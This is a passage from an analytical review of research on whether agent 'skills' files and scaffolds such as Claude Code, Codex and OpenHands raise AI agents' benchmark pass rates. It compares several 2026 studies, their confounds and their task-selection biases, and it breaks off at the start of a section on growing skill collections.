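| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
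| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |

Without skills, changing the scaffold changes GPT-5.5's score by 4.7 points, Opus 4.7's by 0.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 2.2. Skills add between 11.1 and 24.8 points across the same six model-scaffold pairs. Relative to the scaffold gap, the gain from skills is smallest for GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, at 15.8 points against 4.7. With skills, changing the scaffold changes the three models' scores by 0.8, 8.1 and 8.0 points respectively, still less than the smallest gain from skills.

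By the formula Li and colleagues use for their error bars, each pass rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, and the difference between two pass rates has a margin of about 8.5. Every gain from adding skills is larger than that 8.5-point margin, but none of the three gaps between scaffolds without skills is.

### The same skills in different scaffolds

How much skills help depends on the scaffold. The same skills raised Opus 4.7's score by 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 points in OpenHands. Almost all of Claude Code's advantage over OpenHands for this model appears only with skills.

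The run records suggest different causes for different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened one of the task's skills in 90.4% of its runs in Gemini CLI but in only 54.0% in OpenHands. When it opened one, it passed 63.0% of the time in Gemini CLI and 68.7% in OpenHands, so Gemini CLI's advantage seems to come from getting the model to read skills more often. Opus 4.7 opened skills slightly less often in Claude Code (68.2%) than in OpenHands (74.3%), so its larger lift in Claude Code must come from something later in the run. One candidate is effort, since with skills available Opus 4.7 used roughly 6.4 million tokens per run in Claude Code and 1.1 million in OpenHands. Adding skills raised its token use by almost half in Claude Code and cut it by 38% in OpenHands. The Claude Code counts are approximate, but a sixfold difference is too large to be an accounting error.

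The interaction could partly be chance. By the formula, two lifts must differ by about 12 points to rule out chance, and the largest difference in the table is 7.1. The formula overstates the noise somewhat because it ignores that every condition uses the same 87 tasks. A design with more scaffolds per model tests the interaction better.

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on the same 87 tasks, again with three attempts each. The scaffolds were Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that connects models to outside services. The table gives the pass rate without skills, followed by the lift from adding them.

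| Model | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.1% (+11.9) | 30.7% (+17.2) | 24.1% (+19.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% (+10.3) | 35.6% (+14.6) | 36.4% (+11.9) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3% (+4.6) | 3.4% (+13.8) | 13.4% (+11.1) |

As in SkillsBench, skills help DeepSeek more than a better scaffold does. They add 10 to 15 points, while the scaffolds differ by 2.3. For GPT-5.5, moving from OpenCode to Codex without skills adds 18 points, which is more than skills add in Codex and nearly as much as they add in OpenCode. GPT-5.5 passes 43.7% of the tasks in OpenCode with skills, about as many as in Codex without them. The two gains partly overlap. GPT-5.5 passes 54% of the tasks in Codex with skills, compared with the roughly 62% it would pass if the gains added up.

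So the small scaffold gaps in SkillsBench depend on which scaffolds Li and colleagues compared. The 18-point gap is well beyond noise, although comparing the best and worst of three scaffolds overstates the effect of scaffolds a little, since three noisy scores always have some spread. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of skills for investment management, supports the same reading. It recommends reporting lifts separately for low and high baselines, because a scaffold's tools, prompts and step limits determine how much is left for a skill to add.

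The average lift also hides opposite effects on single tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some pairs of model and scaffold and hurt others. In one such task, the agent has to schedule exams. The skills favour integer programming, an exact method that needs careful setup, although the agent may use rougher methods. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three attempts without skills, once using a simple search that improves a schedule step by step. With skills, it ran out of time on all three attempts. In one, it set up the exact method wrongly and spent the rest of the run repairing it. GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts with the same skills and scaffold, and in one of them it switched to a rougher method after the exact one failed.

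Different teams also measure different gains from skills with the same model and scaffold. GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 19.7 points in the original study but 11.9 in the study by Cheng and colleagues, even though they explicitly told their agents to use the skills. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reran the benchmark by Li and colleagues and measured a gain of 21.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands, compared with 13.6 originally. The gain measured in a single study is therefore uncertain by perhaps 8 points, about as much as the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands for Opus 4.7.

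### The lift in model generations

The lift from skills can also be compared with the gain from a new model release. In OpenHands without skills, Opus 4.7 passed 42.1% of the tasks and its successor, Opus 4.8, passed 45.7%. With skills, Opus 4.7 passed 53.1%, a lift of 11.1 points, which is about three times the 3.6-point gain between the two releases. Similarly, MiniMax's M2.7 with skills (34.9%) beat the newer M3 without them (29.7%). GLM 5.1 with skills passed 58.4%, more than any model in the study passed without them.

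A user can also combine skills with a newer model, but the gains overlap here too. Opus 4.8 gained only 8.4 points from the skills and finished at 54.1%, one point ahead of Opus 4.7.

These comparisons cannot give a true compute-equivalent gain, because no plain Claude model in the study scores 53.1%. Dividing the training compute of Opus 4.8 by that of Opus 4.7 would give a lower bound, but Anthropic publishes neither figure. The ratio would also be close to 1, however useful the skills were, if the newer release improved through better fine-tuning. Extrapolating, as in the estimate of 400 for LATS, would be even less reliable, because the 3.6-point gap between the releases is smaller than the margin of error on either score.

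### Does the design favour skills?

Several features of SkillsBench make the skills look better than they would on an ordinary sample of work.

The most important caveat is how Li and colleagues selected the benchmark's tasks. Reviewers ran each candidate with and without its skills, and Li and colleagues rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference. Their checklist for contributors also asked for tasks that are significantly easier with skills. They had no rule for selecting tasks on which scaffolds differ. The benchmark therefore over-represents the effect of skills relative to that of scaffolds.

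A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose n of the 313 rejected submissions were sound tasks with zero lift. Including them would reduce the average lift to 16.6 × 87 / (87 + n). It would take about 220 such tasks to reduce it to 4.7 points, the largest scaffold gap in the study. That many is unlikely, because reviewers also rejected tasks for faulty solutions, artificial data and machine-written instructions. Halving the lift, however, would take only 87. The calculation also omits tasks that contributors never submitted because they had read the checklist. But 13 of the 87 accepted tasks had a negative average lift, so reviewers did not accept only tasks where skills helped.

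Other studies select tasks more aggressively. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of this literature, describes an experiment on large skill libraries that kept a SkillsBench task only if every one of its skills had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. The experiment's write-up does not state whether the runs used to choose the tasks were separate from those used to measure the effect. If they were the same, lucky runs could inflate the result.

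The skills in SkillsBench are also unusually good and closely matched to their tasks. Li and colleagues drew them from the top quarter of a quality scale, and they average 10.1 out of 12, against 6.2 for public skills in general. Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the benchmark's first version, found that every skill file the reviewers examined came from the person who had submitted the task. One task asks for changes in hedge funds' holdings between two quarters of 2025, and its skill included a script for comparing exactly those two quarters. In the June version an automated check enforces the ban on such details, but the hedge fund task is still among the ten that gain most from skills, rising from 0% to 68.5%. Evaluating Evals says the average lift may be an upper bound, partly because the benchmark always supplies the right skill.

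Some of the gain probably comes from satisfying the checking script. Li and colleagues audited the ten tasks with the largest gains and attributed them partly to skills supplying the exact file format that the script inspects. Supplying the format raises the pass rate without making the agent better at the underlying work, though it still helps users who need that format.

The baselines also differ, because SkillsBench compares a skill with no skill but a scaffold with another working scaffold. If scaffolds were also compared with nothing, they would win easily, since a model with no scaffold would pass none of the tasks and the whole 33.9% would count as scaffold gain. The equivalent test for skills is to replace one relevant skill with another. Cheng and colleagues did this on the 23 tasks that have a single skill, using the most relevant alternative from public collections. The pass rate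 fell by 7.2 points for GPT-5.5 and by 4.3 points for each of the other two models, which is in the same range as many scaffold gaps. Skills come out far ahead of scaffolds only when the baseline is no skill, which is the relevant comparison for someone who already runs a mature scaffold and has no skills.

Finally, a skill adds text to the context, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether irrelevant text of the same length would have helped. Their results make length an unlikely explanation. The five tasks with the longest skill files gained only 0.7 points on average, while tasks with short or medium-length files gained about 20. Skills that the models wrote for themselves also add text, but they lowered the pass rate.

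*SkillCenter* (2026) includes the missing control, three irrelevant skills of matching length, but on other tasks. On general programming and data problems, skills picked by keyword search never did better than the irrelevant ones. On problems whose conventions appear only in the skill, the right skill was decisive. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) uses a similar control, a skill about setting up office supplies that is within 1% of the real skill's length. That paper covers only model-written skills, so the curated skills of SkillsBench still lack such a test.

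### Ordinary software skills

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these advantages by starting from the skill instead of the task. It took 98 software engineering skills from a public marketplace and paired each with a real software project on GitHub. A language model read each skill and wrote ten realistic requests that call for it, with instructions not to reveal the skill's methods. The model then turned each request's acceptance criteria into automatic tests. Agents attempted every request once with the skill and once without. The scaffold loaded the skill by explicit command, so no agent could overlook it.

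The 3,920 comparisons covered four pairs of agent and model: Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, Codex with Kimi K2.6, Claude Code with Kimi K2.6, and Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. The share of tests passed rose from 76.6% without skills to 76.9% with them. In 69% of the comparisons, the outcome was the same with and without skills.

Han and colleagues tested each skill using its ten differences, one per request. They calculated how often an average that large would arise if each difference were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and counted the effect as real if the result was under 5%. By this test, 4 of the 98 skills helped, 2 did harm and 92 had no detectable effect. The average effect was below zero for 48 skills, though mostly by a point or two.

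With 98 skills and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce up to five apparent effects, and the study found six. Only the largest gain and the largest loss are convincing. The best skill, for a library that manages program settings, raised the score by 17.7 points and helped in all four pairs. Without it, agents used the expected library in half of their runs and otherwise wrote a fragile substitute. The worst skill, on a technique for running several operations at once in Python, lowered the score by 17.0 points, with similar losses in all four pairs. Ten requests per skill are too few to detect a steady gain of two or three points, so skills with no detectable effect may still have a small one.

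When a skill did harm, it was often because the agent copied its example too closely. In one task, the agent had to write four workflow files in a named folder. Without the skill, Haiku 4.5 used the right folder and passed all 16 tests. With the skill, it put the files in the folder used in the skill's template and failed 14 of the tests.

The largest gain in any single pair came from a skill about a testing tool called Vitest, which raised GPT-5.4-mini's score in Codex by 41.3 points. The other three pairs showed little or no consistent gain. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini usually failed to install Vitest and submitted code it had not run, while the other pairs already installed it in nine or ten of the ten requests. The useful part of the skill was therefore the instruction to install the tool and run the tests, which a scaffold could require on every software task.

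Kimi K2.6 ran in both scaffolds, so the same calculation is possible as in SkillsBench. Without skills it scored 77.6% in Codex and 78.5% in Claude Code. Skills changed its score by −0.3 points in Codex and +0.6 points in Claude Code. Neither the scaffold nor the skills made much difference on these tasks. Forty of the 98 skills helped Kimi in one scaffold and hurt it in the other, but with effects this small, much of this is probably noise.

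Weak models don't explain the contrast with SkillsBench, because two of the same models appear there. In OpenHands, Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points from SkillsBench's skills and GPT-5.4 Mini gained 11.5. Different scoring rules don't fully explain it either, since the average gain on the normalized scale is about 1.5% in SWE-Skills-Bench and 25.5% in SkillsBench. The remaining differences are subject matter and task selection. Software engineering is familiar to language models and was among the fields that gained least in SkillsBench, but it still gained 11.6 points. SkillsBench kept tasks partly because skills helped on them, while SWE-Skills-Bench did not select tasks this way, so selection must account for some of the gap between that 11.6 and the 0.3 in SWE-Skills-Bench.

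SWE-Skills-Bench is biased in the other direction. A model wrote its requests after being told to hide the skill's methods, and its tests check only what the requests state. The tests therefore cannot cover a team's unwritten conventions, where a skill should be most useful.

### Newer models

Li and colleagues' results end with models from the first half of 2026. Vals AI has run the benchmark on later models, most recently on November 19, 2026. With skills, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest at 69.8%, ahead of Grok 4.5 at 66.0% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 65.9%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored 60.4%. Vals AI charts the gain from skills for ten of its 36 entries, in descending order from 25.4 points for MiniMax-M3 to 17.6 for Grok 4.6. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 21.0 points, so strong recent models can still gain as much as the older ones did. If these are the ten largest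 gains, as the order suggests, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which are not in the chart, gained less than 17.6 points each.

In two further tests, stronger models made better use of skills than weaker ones. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) compares eight models and reports that the leading ones turn a skill's guidance into fully correct work far more often. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) reports gains of up to 31.1 points for leading and mid-level models, and almost none for weak ones, on tasks it classes as sensitive to skills. The second result is partly circular, because a task usually gets that label when the leading models benefit from the skill.

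*AutoOntologyBench* (2026) compared scaffolds on a task of organising scientific knowledge into formal categories. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 47.3% of the time in OpenCode, 47.6% in Codex and 49.9% in Claude Code. The 2.6-point spread is close to what SkillsBench found for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but AutoOntologyBench involved no skills.

No published experiment has yet tested every combination of scaffold and skill on the current leading models. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one in progress. It will run 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, in each of four scaffolds with no skill, with a curated skill, and with a whole library of skills that the agent must choose from. Every scaffold gets the same tools for a given task, because a scaffold with better built-in tools would otherwise seem to gain less from skills. This avoids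 the flaw that made Starace's comparison of scaffolds on GAIA hard to interpret. The benchmark so far has only four tasks, two in materials science and two in biology, and the researchers who contributed the tasks also contributed the skills. It can separate the effects of model, scaffold and skill on specialist laboratory work, but four tasks are too few to estimate an average gain.

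## Do skills give a model specialist knowledge it lacked?

A skill can raise a pass rate in three ways, and only one of them gives the model knowledge it lacked.

A skill can elicit an ability the model already has. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes a one-line skill for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. The skill tells the agent to check that each name in a note matches exactly one of the user's contacts before it requests money through Venmo, a payment app. Any recent model has already learned that two contacts can share a name, so the line only makes the agent check at the right moment. The estimated effect on success was +0.50 for tasks about shared expenses and −0.67 for tasks involving a single app, where the agent cross-checked irrelevant contacts.

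A skill can also state a convention or preference that the grader expects. Skills raised the pass rate on one SkillsBench task, parsing a three-dimensional scene, from 0% to 59.3%. Li and colleagues credit the skill with giving the exact file format that the checking script inspects. Somebody chose that format, and expertise in graphics would not reveal it.

Finally, a skill can supply information. *SkillCenter* includes skills drawn from research papers, each recording details of one study, such as the exact dose of a reagent. A model that has not memorised the paper cannot work out these details.

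Extra control conditions can show whether a skill helps by eliciting an ability, stating a convention, or supplying information. If it elicits an ability, a short reminder containing no domain facts should produce the same gain, and so should a skill that the model writes from memory. If it states a convention, the gain should disappear when the task description gives every agent that convention. A gain that remains under both controls comes from information. Letting an agent without the skill search the web would then show whether that information was already public.

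*SkillCenter* comes closest to this design because it uses irrelevant skills as a control. On tasks built around an invented rule, such as a made-up checksum, the four models tested solved none without the right skill and 72% to 100% with it. On 18 tasks about details from real studies, the right skill raised the score from 0% to between 61% and 78%. Skills did not help on ordinary programming and data tasks, which the models already passed 87% to 96% of the time.

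These models had to answer in one response without tools, so they could not look anything up, and the tasks about real studies only required values given in the skill. The experiment shows that a model can use information it receives, but not how often real work depends on such information. SkillsBench has more realistic tasks for measuring that.

### Where the largest gains come from

Li and colleagues report the lift for eight fields, and the last column of the table converts it to normalized gain.

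| Field | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Lift | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media and content | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
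| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Li and colleagues explain the ranking by arguing that skills help most where a field's procedures are rare in training text, and least in fields like programming, where examples and good tools are plentiful. The fields with the largest and smallest lifts fit this explanation. On the normalized scale, however, five of the eight fields fall between 18% and 21%, and finance, with its specialized filings, is level with mathematics. Without skills, models also passed 42.0% of natural science tasks, more than in any other field except mathematics.

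A few tasks account for much of these average gains. The pass rate on one software engineering task, about a language model's prefix cache (its store of text it has already processed), rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. Without that task, the lift in software engineering would be about 6 points instead of 11.6. Across the benchmark, the ten tasks that gained most rose by 67.0 points on average, and the other 77 by about 10. Those ten tasks account for almost half of the total lift.

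| Task | Without skills | With skills | What Li and colleagues credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a prefix cache | 1.9% | 94.4% | A ready-made script with tuned settings |
| Detecting network intrusions | 0.0% | 81.5% | The right data source and a quirk in reading it |
| Comparing hedge fund filings | 0.0% | 68.5% | A ready-made script with tuned settings |
| Counting flood days | 1.9% | 68.5% | The right data source and a quirk in reading it |
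| Analysing protein expression | 11.1% | 77.8% | A rule for the calculation that the checks test |
| Locating earthquakes relative to plates | 3.7% | 68.5% | A rule for the calculation that the checks test |
| Auditing software dependencies | 1.9% | 61.1% | Not specified |
| Parsing a 3D scene | 0.0% | 59.3% | The exact file format that the checks inspect |
| Explaining why lakes are warming | 5.6% | 61.1% | Not specified |
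| Scheduling factory jobs | 0.0% | 55.6% | A rule for the calculation that the checks test |

Four of the ten tasks (floods, earthquakes, lakes and proteins) are natural science by subject. If the benchmark classifies them that way, the other ten natural science tasks gained about 15 points on average, slightly less than the benchmark as a whole. The high figure for natural science would then come from four skills that happened to contain a decisive detail.

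Only the flood and intrusion skills clearly supplied information, and only the 3D skill clearly stated a convention. The others are harder to classify. In the factory task, agents without the skill ignored the machines' maintenance periods when scheduling. The skill explained how to set up the constraints in OR-Tools, a widely used optimisation package. A model trained on text about OR-Tools might have needed only a reminder to respect the maintenance periods, so much of this gain may be elicitation.

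The flood task shows how uncertain such explanations are. In their audit, Li and colleagues credit its skill with providing the data source and explaining a parsing quirk, a header row that is one column short. In a case study in the same paper, they credit it with specifying the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the curve that the USGS uses to estimate how often a river floods. The public copies of the skills rely on published thresholds instead. The difference matters because the distribution is textbook hydrology that a model has very probably met in training, whereas textbooks don't cover the parsing quirk.

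Li and colleagues list further confounds. The models may have seen some of the tasks in training. Anthropic has trained its Claude models to recognize the skill format, which could help them use any skill, whatever its content. Cybersecurity and media have so few tasks that they treat the gains in those two domains as descriptive. They also did not compare skills with plain documentation that the agent retrieves, so they cannot separate the effect of a skill's facts from that of its steps, examples and code.

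### Skills that agents write for themselves

A model that already has the knowledge in a curated skill should be able to write the skill itself. Li and colleagues tested this by splitting each task between two sessions. An agent first inspected the task and wrote skills following Anthropic's guide to skill writing, but was told not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills available.

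The models scored lower with the self-written skills than with no skills. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code fell from 43.0% to 34.9%, GPT-5.5 in Codex from 46.8% to 35.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI from 36.0% to 24.5%. Curated skills had raised the same three scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

The run records suggest that these results have a more complicated explanation than curated skills containing knowledge the models cannot produce. In Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of the 12 runs that Li and colleagues audited contained no mention of the generated skills. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one workspace, and in one case the writing session used up the run before the agent had produced an answer. When agents did use a self-written skill, they could repeat its mistakes. A skill for a 3D-scan task stated that the coordinates were in millimetres, and two agents ran its conversion script and reported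 a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warns against this assumption. In the clearest success, the agent had written its skill inside the graded workspace and listed the items that the checks look for, which made the skill more like an answer key.

A skill that a model never reads should leave its score unchanged, so unread skills alone cannot explain a loss of 11 points. Missing runs could explain at most about 3 points. Because part of the loss is unexplained, the experiment is weak evidence about what the models know.

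Other researchers got different results. In *OpenSkill*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.2 on an earlier version of SkillsBench. Skills that the model wrote in a single pass lowered Opus 4.6's score by 1.6 points and raised GPT 5.2's by 7.2. When Opus 4.6 used Anthropic's skill-writing method and revised its drafts, it gained 9.2 points. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, by contrast, nine model configurations did not improve significantly with model-written skills on 56 data-science tasks. The skills were redundant where models already did well, and their advice sometimes conflicted with the task's requirements where models did moderately well. Where models did badly, the obstacle was statistical reasoning, which the skills did not improve.

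### Following instructions or reaching the goal

Much of the evidence against the idea that skills give a model specialist knowledge it lacked comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, June 2026). Agents generated about 1,000 tasks from about 500 public skills published by well-known organisations. Nineteen pairs of model and scaffold then attempted the tasks with and without the skills, producing about 38,000 valid runs. A language model graded each run on two 100-point scales. Goal completion measures whether the output is correct and complete. Instruction following measures whether the agent worked as the skill prescribes, including its choice of libraries and its naming rules.

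Shaposhnikov and colleagues take a large gain in goal completion to mean that a skill supplied missing knowledge, and a large gain in instruction following to mean that it changed how the agent works. Skills raised Opus 4.8's goal completion from 93.3 to 97.5 and its instruction following from 59.8 to 88.0. Most other models showed the same pattern, so by this test skills mainly convey preferences about how to work.

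The tasks were too easy to support that conclusion. Without the skill, Opus 4.8 was only 6.7 points short of full marks on goal completion, and the skill closed 63% of that gap. The gap on instruction following was much larger, and the skill closed 70% of it, so relative to the room for improvement, skills helped almost as much with goal completion as with instruction following. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect and attribute it partly to the difficulty of generating hard tasks automatically. They also discarded skills that need a database, a running service or an existing code repository, which are the skills most likely to contain local knowledge.

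The instruction-following scores are biased towards skills because the grading criteria come from the skill itself, and an agent without the skill has no access to them. All of the paper's listed authors work at Tessl, whose registry supplied the skill listings.

Some of the criteria are also facts about the world. One skill covers the command-line tool of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which replaced its old command, `huggingface-cli`, with `hf`. The task was to repair a script that failed because it used the old command. Without the skill, the agent kept the old command. The grader counted this as a failure to follow instructions, but the agent's knowledge was also out of date, so it missed why the script was broken. The skill supplied the new command.

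The ranking of fields also depends on the measure. In instruction following, media and file processing gained most, at 38.1 points, while scientific computing gained 17.0 points, the second-smallest gain of 14 categories. On SkillsBench, natural science had the largest lift. Shaposhnikov and colleagues conclude that a skill has the most effect when it spells out a workflow and the least when it offers general principles.

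### Skills as procedural anchors

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how skills change agents' runs. They had agents attempt tasks from three benchmarks several times and turned the records into either a cleaned-up log or a SKILL.md file. Agents then tried the same tasks with the skill, with the log, or with neither. A language model compared 528 matched sets of three runs and judged the skill's effect in each set.

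In 65.7% of cases, the judge classed the skill as a procedural anchor, meaning that it gave the agent a usable order of steps, a checklist or a plan for verifying the result. In 4.5%, the skill supplied concrete domain knowledge that the agent lacked. The changes in failure rates are consistent with this. Software environment setup failures fell from 5.3% of runs without skills to 0.2% with them, and wrong output formats fell from 7.4% to 3.2%, while algorithm mistakes barely changed, from 8.3% to 7.4%. Skills raised the overall success rate only slightly, from 59.1% to 61.9%.

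The 4.5% figure does not show whether expert-written skills supply knowledge, because the skills it covers came from the agents' own attempts. They could contain only what an agent already knew or had found out by trying, whereas a skill written by a hydrologist could contain more. Jiang and colleagues had a person check the categories of behaviour in their analysis, but not the judge's verdicts on knowledge and procedure.

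A procedure can also supply information. Jiang and colleagues compared the skills with two lighter kinds of guidance on 26 command-line tasks. A short plan derived from the task instructions led to 47.7% success, no better than the 50.0% that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached without help in the matching runs. Success was 59.2% with a template that told the agent to start with tests, 62.3% with the log and 79.2% with the skill. If only an orderly plan mattered, the short plan should have helped. The skill probably also passed on discoveries from earlier attempts, such as a workaround for a package that fails to install. Under the three-way distinction, this counts as supplied information, even though the agents had found it themselves.

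If skills mainly make an agent more consistent, good feedback from its tools might have the same effect. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) argues this from 180 runs on offensive cybersecurity tasks, in which the agents already had tools that returned fast, detailed and reliable results. Adding attack templates, lessons from earlier work or a full set of skills raised the success rate by at most 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from −6.8 to +24.6. That interval includes both zero and the 18.9-point gain that SkillsBench found for cybersecurity, so the two results do not conflict. Tool feedback is a plausible substitute for skills, but 180 runs are too few to confirm it.

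### Knowledge from the open web

An agent with web access might gather a skill's information without an expert. Yan and colleagues' OpenSkill system starts from a task description and the task's working environment. It searches documentation, code repositories, papers and web pages, then drafts up to four skills. Without access to the benchmark's own checks, it writes tests from facts it has found, such as the number of rows in a public dataset, and revises the skills up to three times.

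| Condition | Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | GPT 5.2 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Best method without web research | 34.7% | 33.3% |
| OpenSkill, with web research | 43.6% | 42.1% |
| Human-written skills | 44.5% | 44.8% |

Judging roughly from these rows, a little under half of the lift from human-written skills needs only what the model already knows and some structure for using it. Most of the rest seems to need only public sources. Human-written skills added 0.9 points beyond OpenSkill for Opus 4.6 and 2.7 points for GPT 5.2.

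The division favors OpenSkill because the system writes skills for the specific task it is given, while a curated skill has to serve a whole class of tasks. The human-written skills are also public, so a web search could find some of them, although Yan and colleagues filtered the benchmark's name out of every query and audited for leaks. OpenSkill also tests and revises its drafts, so not all of its advantage over the offline methods comes from the web. *SkillAlchemy* (2026) reports how much processing matters in another system that builds skills from sources. Removing any one of that system's four main components lowered GPT-5.5's pass rate by 5.0 to 15.7 points in three fields of SkillsBench, although every version had the same access to sources.

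The averages also hide large differences between fields. In manufacturing, Opus 4.6 passed none of the tasks with OpenSkill's skills and 46.7% with human-written ones. In health, GPT 5.2 scored 27.9% with OpenSkill's skills, slightly less than with no skill, and 90.0% with human-written ones. There are fewer than 90 tasks across eleven fields, so each of these figures is based on very few tasks.

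The health tasks probably did not require knowledge that only experts have. Opus 4.6 rose from 24.8% to 69.6% with the health skills it built from the web, and to 80.0% with the human-written ones. Most of what those tasks required was therefore online, and GPT 5.2 either failed to find it or failed to turn it into a usable skill. The manufacturing tasks are more likely to have required knowledge the models lacked, since neither model passed any of them with its web-built skills. But GPT 5.2 also scored zero with the human-written skills, so the knowledge in them was not enough for every model.

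### Scaffolds that carry knowledge

Like skills, search engines and solved examples, both covered in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, give the model information that may be missing from its weights. A solved example can also show the grader's preferred format.

A scaffold can also hold knowledge about a kind of task. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and could use any technique, including retrieved examples and programs that solve the problem directly. Each had 195 labelled questions to learn from, and the final score came from 3,900 hidden ones. The best scaffolds nearly doubled the small model's accuracy. They sorted questions by type, gave parts of the reasoning to ordinary code and enforced the answer format. On one of the four tests, which asks what a character believes after the world changes, the stronger models found that fixed rules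 could determine the answers.

Those rules are know-how about a narrow class of problems, written by a stronger model and delivered without a skill folder. They improved the weaker of the two tested models more than the other, as would be expected if the stronger one already had some of the structure they supplied. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions the builders could not reduce to rules, such as what one character thinks another believes about a third.

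A general scaffold like Claude Code comes with little domain content because its makers want it to work for everyone. A developer who adds domain content can get the same kind of gain that skills give, but the scaffold is then specialized for one kind of work. With skills, the scaffold stays general and loads domain content only when a task needs it. Skills usually contain more specialist knowledge than scaffolds because of what people choose to put in each, but a scaffold could technically contain the same knowledge.

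### How much expertise fits in a file?

Web research cannot find knowledge that nobody has written down. Some expertise is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully state it. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is worse than the readings suggest and be unable to say why. A skill written by an expert can contain only what the expert can put into words.

Researchers have measured how much skills help with medical knowledge that is easy to state. *MedSkill-E2* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in Claude Code and Codex on 154 medical tasks, such as calculating clinical risk scores, correcting laboratory values and screening studies against inclusion criteria. The skills came from public libraries or from published methods that the researchers organised into procedures. Average accuracy was 19.4% without a skill, 38.4% when the agent could use a skill as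 it saw fit, and 82.3% when the prompt told it to read the skill and apply its steps.

The 63-point difference between no skill and a fully used one is much larger than it would be on typical medical tasks. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, and Hua and colleagues kept a benchmark task only if an agent failed it alone, failed it when free to use the skill, and passed it when told to apply the skill. They also blocked outside searches, so the agents could not look up the formulas. They caution that agents' underuse of available skills may not be widespread in medicine.

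The jump from 38.4% to 82.3% came with an extra prompt that contained no medical knowledge, and the agent had the same file in both conditions. Hua and colleagues then reworded several skills, keeping only rules that the originals supported, and raised accuracy by 33 to 55 points on new tasks of the same kind. Access to specialist information is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to recognise when a rule applies. A skill can fail to prompt this even after the agent has opened it.

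Judgement is harder to put into a file and harder to measure. *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) describes a tool that collects a named expert's public writing and talks and condenses them into a skill. Kassis works at K-Dense, which publishes the tool. He tested skills for four experts and distinguished between giving the agent access to an expert's statements, making its answers sound like the expert, and leading it to decide as the expert would.

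The skills clearly gave agents access to the experts' statements. Agents with the skill answered all 20 obscure questions about the experts' documented positions, while agents relying on memory answered at most 10. Kassis had written the questions from the same material as the skills, so a perfect score was to be expected. A plain keyword search over that material answered 15 to 17, and the sample was too small to show that the skill's condensed file was better than the search.

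The tests of judgement could not detect an effect because the model already gave the recommended answer almost every time. Agents had to find problems planted in engineering tasks, and every version, including the one with no skill, found 94% to 97% of them. On 16 new situations that called for the expert's principles, every version scored 94% to 100%. A useful test would need decisions on which the expert and the model disagree.

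Experts' decisions may reveal more than their explanations. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) addresses the problem that interviews depend on experts being able to describe their own reasoning. It proposes having a language model study what experts did in particular situations and write down the underlying rules, which could then help novices. For fields like medicine, Kassis suggests having an agent observe an expert at work for months, ask about decisions while the details are fresh, and turn recurring cues and exceptions into a skill that the expert can correct. To test whether the agent had learned any of the expert's judgement, Kassis would hold back later cases and compare the agent's choices with the expert's, including which warning signs each noticed and when each stopped looking.

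## What changes when a collection keeps growing and has many authors?

One expert's skill helps with one class of task. A growing public collection might improve a released model's performance on many more classes, but only if the new entries add something the old ones lack.

### The growth record

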